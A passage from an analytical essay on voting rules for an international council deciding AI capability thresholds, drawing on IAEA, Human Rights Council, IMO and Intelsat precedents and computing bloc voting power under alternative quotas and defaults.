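The Council never voted on whether the assessment was right, because the motion to discuss it failed. If an AI threshold agreement required its council to vote before considering a technical report, opponents could block the report at the same early stage. The agreement could avoid this by putting every such report on the council's agenda automatically.

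### Nuclear findings on Israel and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a common model for AI governance because its inspectors examine technical evidence. Its member states also vote in two bodies, which have produced very different results. All members meet once a year in the General Conference. A Board of 35 states meets more often and decides, among other things, whether a state has broken its inspection commitments. Ordinary decisions in both bodies need a majority of those voting yes or no.

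| | Yes–no–abstain | Proposed by | Leading opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang debate, Human Rights Council, 2022 | 17–19–11 | United States, Britain and others | China | Rejected |
| Israel's nuclear capabilities, IAEA General Conference, 2013 | 43–51–32 | Arab states | United States, Israel | Rejected |
| Israel's nuclear capabilities, IAEA General Conference, 2015 | 43–61–33 | Arab states | United States, Israel | Rejected |
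| Iran's non-compliance, IAEA Board, 2025 | 19–3–11 | United States, Britain, France, Germany | Russia, China | Adopted |

The Arab states' resolutions expressed concern about Israel's nuclear capabilities and called on it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and open all its nuclear sites to inspection. The facts were largely undisputed, since most governments believe that Israel has nuclear weapons. Israel had not broken the treaty, because it had never signed it. The United States argued that singling out Israel would harm plans for a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East.

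A similar resolution had passed in 2009, by 49 votes to 45. Support then fell slightly, to 43 in both 2013 and 2015, while opposition grew from 45 to 61. Israel and the United States defeated the resolution mainly by bringing out more votes against it. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said after the 2015 vote that he had spoken to more than thirty foreign leaders about the resolution. Any large state that expects a damaging finding could lobby in the same way.

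The same demand wins much more support in the General Assembly, which adopts a resolution on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East every year. The resolution calls for Israel to join the treaty and accept inspections, and it passed by 145 votes to six in December 2025. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows how states voted at the committee stage. No EU member voted with the United States. Fifteen abstained, eleven voted yes and Bulgaria did not vote. Australia, Britain and Canada abstained, while Japan and South Korea voted yes.

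The Assembly also adopted its text by large majorities in 2013 and 2015, so timing does not explain the difference. Allies that do not support Israel in the Assembly did so at the IAEA. One likely reason is that a resolution from a technical agency carries more weight than one of the Assembly's many annual texts, so the United States and Israel worked harder to stop it. If so, the Assembly's voting records understate how closely American allies would vote together on a threshold finding with real consequences.

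On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its inspection commitments, the first such finding in almost twenty years. Britain, France, Germany and the United States proposed the resolution after the agency's director general reported that Iran had failed to explain nuclear material at several undeclared sites. Nineteen members voted yes. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted no, eleven members abstained and two did not vote.

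Russia and China could not have blocked the resolution even if all eleven abstaining members had joined them. It would still have passed by 19 votes to 14, largely because the United States and its partners held about half of the Board's 35 seats. On the Human Rights Council, by contrast, African and Asia-Pacific states hold 26 of the 47 seats. Whoever chose the members of a council for AI thresholds would therefore have considerable influence over the results of its votes.

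Every member of the Board had the same report from the inspectors, yet the votes followed political lines. Without that evidence, the sponsors might not have attracted all nineteen votes. Several abstaining governments may have accepted the facts but worried about what would follow the vote, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Those eleven members, which included Brazil, India, Pakistan and South Africa, could abstain without affecting the outcome. The model council's rule requires the support of two-thirds of all members, so the finding would have needed 24 of 35 votes and would have failed with 19.

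## How the decision rule changes a bloc's power to block

A different voting rule alone would have reversed the IAEA Board's decision on Iran. The model council shows how much of a bloc's power comes from the rule, because here its blocs stay fixed at 4, 3, 1 and 1 votes and only the rule changes.

### Raising or lowering the quota

The table gives preventive power, the share of winning coalitions that a bloc could defeat by withdrawing. The last column gives the preventive power of any one state when all nine vote separately.

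| Votes needed | Refusals that block | American bloc | Chinese bloc | Each unaligned state | One state, no blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.273 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.431 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.609 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a quota of five, eight of the sixteen possible coalitions of blocs win, and the American bloc can defeat six of them by withdrawing its votes. The other two are China's bloc with both unaligned states, which does not include the American bloc, and the full council, which would still have five votes without it. The American bloc's preventive power is therefore 6/8 = 0.75. It no longer has a veto, but it needs only one partner to block a finding.

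The score for China's bloc drops to 0.25, the same as for a single unaligned state. Any one of the three other players can give the American bloc a majority, and without American votes all three have to agree, so the two extra votes in China's bloc give it no more power.

A quota of seven gives China's bloc a veto as well. The two large blocs together have exactly the seven votes needed, so the unaligned states have no power.

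Under consensus, every state can block alone, so an alliance adds nothing to its members' power to block. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) turns this idea into a test for power measures. If every member of a bloc can block alone, a measure should give the bloc no more power than its members have separately.

Blocs can make consensus easier to reach. If nine states each independently accept strong evidence with probability 0.9, all of them agree 39 percent of the time. If each large bloc makes a single decision, with the same probability of accepting, only four decisions have to be favorable, and the council agrees 66 percent of the time. However, having allies may make it politically easier for a reluctant government to refuse, since a state that refuses alone takes all the blame.

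### Reversing the default

Suppose an expert body makes the finding, and it stands unless six of the nine states vote to overturn it. Blocking the finding now takes six states, whereas before it took only four withholding their votes. The American bloc can no longer block it alone and needs the support of either China's bloc or both unaligned states.

The relevant measure is now Coleman's initiative power, the share of losing coalitions that would win if the bloc joined. A coalition wins here if it can overturn the finding. Eleven of the sixteen coalitions are too small:

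- Three already include the American bloc, either alone or with one unaligned state.
- Three would still be too small if the American bloc joined them: the empty coalition, and each unaligned state by itself.
- Five would succeed if it joined: China's bloc alone, China's bloc with either unaligned state, China's bloc with both, and the two unaligned states together.

The American bloc's initiative power is therefore

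5 / (16 − 5) = 5/11 = 0.455

China's bloc has 3/11, or 0.273, and each unaligned state has 1/11, or 0.091.

The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices do not reflect this change. If a finding takes six votes to overturn, four supporters are enough to keep it, which makes the new rule what mathematicians call the dual of the old one. As *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) explains, both indices are always the same for a game and its dual. The American bloc therefore has a Shapley–Shubik index of 7/12 and a Banzhaf index of 5/8 under either rule, although it can veto findings under only one of them.

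Under simple majority rule, the default would hardly matter, because Coleman's two measures are then equal. The American bloc's power to stop a finding would be 0.75 whether five votes were needed to adopt the finding or to overturn it.

Reversing the default also gives the American bloc a new veto. The other five states are one vote short of overturning a finding on their own, so the bloc could keep a mistaken finding against a Chinese company in force indefinitely.

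The Chemical Weapons Convention already reverses the default for challenge inspections, which one state can request if it suspects another of cheating. According to IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, the treaty's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within twelve hours. The council's discussions cannot delay the inspectors. On the model council, three-quarters would mean seven votes, so the American and Chinese blocs could stop an inspection only by acting together.

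Such a default helps only if someone starts the procedure. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition that launched air strikes on Syria in April 2018 should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

Opponents can also try to change the default itself, as they did at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The engine industry's council, CIMAC, explains that amendments to IMO conventions normally take effect after a set period unless enough states object. In October 2025 the members met to adopt a system that would charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions. Riviera, a maritime news service, reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed "explicit" acceptance instead, which would have made the system harder to bring into force. The shipowners' association BIMCO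 (2025) reports that many states supported the change, while others insisted on the usual procedure.

The opponents delayed the decision without having to win that argument. Brazil asked for a vote on adopting the system, but Saudi Arabia called for a vote to adjourn for a year. According to the environmental network Seas At Risk, the IMO's lawyers ruled that the adjournment vote came first. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* reports that the adjournment passed by 57 votes to 49.

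The IMO's default applies only to amendments that members have already adopted, so the opponents stopped this one before it was adopted. An AI agreement could avoid that weakness if findings took effect as soon as the experts made them and stayed in force while the council was adjourned. Opponents would then have more reason to fight over who appoints the experts.

### Vetoes in the draft superintelligence agreement

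Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives the main decisions to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. All the Council's proactive decisions need consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Other countries may join the Council's debates by invitation, but they have no vote. The United States and China therefore each have a preventive power of 1, with or without allies. If the Council grew to nine members under the same rule, all nine would have a veto.

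If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can immediately change the limits on computing power for training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them, and either member can block that approval. The draft does not make clear whether a member could also veto a change during the thirty days. If it could, an emergency change might last only a few hours.

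An order to pause training is closer to a threshold finding. The technical body can issue one if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the order stands until that body considers it safe to continue. The order needs no prior approval, so training stops unless the order is overturned. But the general veto applies, so either Washington or Beijing could cancel the order alone. Letting findings take effect without prior approval reduces a state or bloc's power to block them only if overturning a finding takes more votes than that state or bloc has.

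The draft's challenge inspections mostly follow those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless that treaty's Executive Council votes to stop them. The draft instead requires consensus in its own Executive Council before an inspection, so either great power could prevent one at its own data centres. Either could presumably also block a ruling that it had violated the agreement. Removing the veto would take an amendment, which also needs both members' consent.

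Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement would be viable without both countries. They are probably right, but blocking a decision would not necessarily end a dispute. Their draft lets any party take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort if it has credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence. A state that could not get an inspection approved might turn to these actions sooner.

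### Votes by equity in an international AI project

William MacAskill's proposal, which Forethought published, would have the United States and eight allies found a joint project to build artificial general intelligence. Other countries and companies could buy in later. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity:

| | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other eight founding members together | 15% |
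| Non-members that follow the project's rules | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could adopt or block them by itself. Major decisions, which include when to deploy a model and how to enforce the agreement, need two-thirds. The list of major decisions does not mention approving training runs or finding that a system has crossed a threshold, so the United States would decide threshold findings alone unless a halt counted as enforcement.

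On major decisions the United States needs another 14.67 percentage points. The other founders have 15, so the nine founders together reach two-thirds with almost nothing to spare. To block a decision that Washington supports, opponents need more than 33.33 of the 48 points outside American hands:

- The eight allied founders have less than half of what they need.
- All the non-founders together have 33 points and fall a third of a point short.
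- The allied founders and the later buyers have 38 points, which is enough.

If the allied founders had equal shares, one of them could block a major decision by joining all the non-founders. China, which is not a founder, could not block one even if it bought the whole 23 percent.

These figures assume that countries hold all the equity. Companies can buy some of the 23 percent but cannot vote, and the draft does not specify whether the two-thirds threshold applies to all equity or only to voting equity. If companies bought the full 23 percent and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, and could take major decisions alone. If all equity counted instead, the companies' shares would have the same effect as votes against. The United States and the non-members would together have only 62 percent, so the allied founders could block a major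 decision by voting together against it.

The proposal's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. Six of the nine would have to agree, so any four could block, as on the model council. Four allies could then block a decision the United States wanted, whatever their equity. But the draft treaty text at the end of the proposal leaves this requirement out. Without it, the allied founders could not block a major decision by themselves if countries held all the equity.

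### What the remedies cost

A rule that makes true findings harder to block can also make false ones easier to adopt. To compare the two effects, suppose that each large bloc opposes every finding against a system from its own side and supports every finding against a system from the other side. Only the two unaligned states judge the evidence, and each is right nine times in ten. The table gives the chance that a finding takes effect once it comes before the model council.

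| Rule | American system, has crossed | American system, has not crossed | Chinese system, has crossed | Chinese system, has not crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of nine must adopt | 0% | 0% | 81% | 1% |
| Five of nine must adopt | 81% | 1% | 99% | 19% |
| All nine must adopt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stands unless six of nine overturn it | 99% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Developer's state recused, five of the other eight must adopt | 81% | 1% | 99% | 19% |
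| Developer's whole bloc recused, two-thirds of the rest must adopt | 99% | 19% | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the quota from six to five works well in this comparison because true findings against American systems go from impossible to likely, while false ones remain rare. The main technical drawback is that one mistaken unaligned state can now complete a false finding against a Chinese system. The change also has a political drawback, since five governments could order a halt that the other four, including the United States, reject.

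A quota that falls over time would give opponents time to negotiate without letting them block a decision permanently. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes such a rule at Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 percent from other members. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so European members could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. MacAskill's AI proposal is modelled on Intelsat but has no falling quota.

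The model council could require six votes at first and five after sixty days, so that the American bloc could delay a finding but not block it. But a sixty-day delay matters more for AI than for satellites, because a developer could finish training the system in that time. The delay would be safer if training stopped while the council deliberated.

Reversing the default lets the most true findings stand, but it relies heavily on the experts. In the example, nobody can overturn a false finding against a Chinese system, because China's bloc and both unaligned states together have only five votes. A time limit would reduce this risk. An expert finding could take effect for thirty days, like the emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft, and then need five votes to continue. A false finding against a Chinese system would still stop training for a month, but the chance of a longer halt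 would fall from 100 to 19 percent.

Under the council's present rule, recusing the state whose developer is involved would change nothing, though it seems fair. The United States would have refused to support the finding anyway, and the other eight states would still need six votes. Recusal helps only if the quota also falls, in which case the results in the table are identical to those for five of nine.

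Recusing the whole bloc would have a much larger effect, because it would give the rival bloc most of the remaining votes. If China and its allies could not vote on a Chinese system, the American bloc would have four of the remaining six votes and could adopt any finding it liked. On Scher and colleagues' two-member Executive Council, recusing just one state would leave its rival to decide alone, which neither great power is likely to accept.

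Ordinary rotation of seats would not guarantee that each alliance stays below the four votes needed for a veto. Suppose the United States and China keep permanent seats, and the council draws the other seven at random from twelve American allies, eight Chinese allies and eight unaligned states. The American side would then have a veto in 67 percent of draws, the Chinese side in 31 percent, and at least one of them in 85 percent. Developers could also time a risky training run for a year when their government had enough allies on the council. A cap of three seats per alliance would solve both problems, but members would have to agree on an official list of each alliance's members.

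A secret ballot would make it harder for a great power to punish allies that break with it. The October 2025 shipping vote was a roll call, and Seas At Risk reports that the United States lobbied national capitals and individuals beforehand. CIMAC notes that Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained after supporting the system in April. Pressure may explain these changes, but the governments may also have had their own doubts.

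If secrecy reduced the rate at which American allies copy Washington's vote from 80 to 20 percent, the earlier calculation implies that a well-supported finding that Washington opposed would pass 87 percent of the time instead of 29 percent. But on a council of nine, Washington could sometimes infer how many of its allies voted yes. If a finding passed with six votes and Washington knew that all five non-allies had supported it, exactly one of its three allies must have voted yes, and Washington might put pressure on all three. Secrecy would also leave voters at home unable to check how their government voted, and a government could reject a finding for commercial reasons without having to defend its vote.

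Any of these remedies could lead an outvoted great power to leave the agreement or ignore the finding. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty, and notes that North Korea cited an IAEA resolution among its reasons for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Suppose the United States would leave half the time after losing a vote on one of its own systems. Under the five-vote rule, about 40 percent of true findings against American systems would lead to a halt, compared with none under the six-vote rule. But another 40 percent would lead the United States to leave, which would probably end the agreement's inspections there.

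Treaties can make leaving slower and harder. Finke recommends four months' notice, while Scher and colleagues require twelve months and would also make a departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters. A small country might comply, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China do so.

The shipping talks suggest that a great power may prefer to stay and obstruct. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) recounts that American diplomats walked out in April 2025 and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that backed the charges. Sixty-three delegations endorsed the system anyway. The Americans returned for the next meeting, where the adjournment passed.

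In December 2026 the members deferred adoption a second time, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most countries still supported the original system, but that the meeting approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks. The United States may have returned partly because its ships could not easily avoid rules that foreign ports enforce. The United States would have less reason to return to an AI council, since an American company can train a model entirely within the country.
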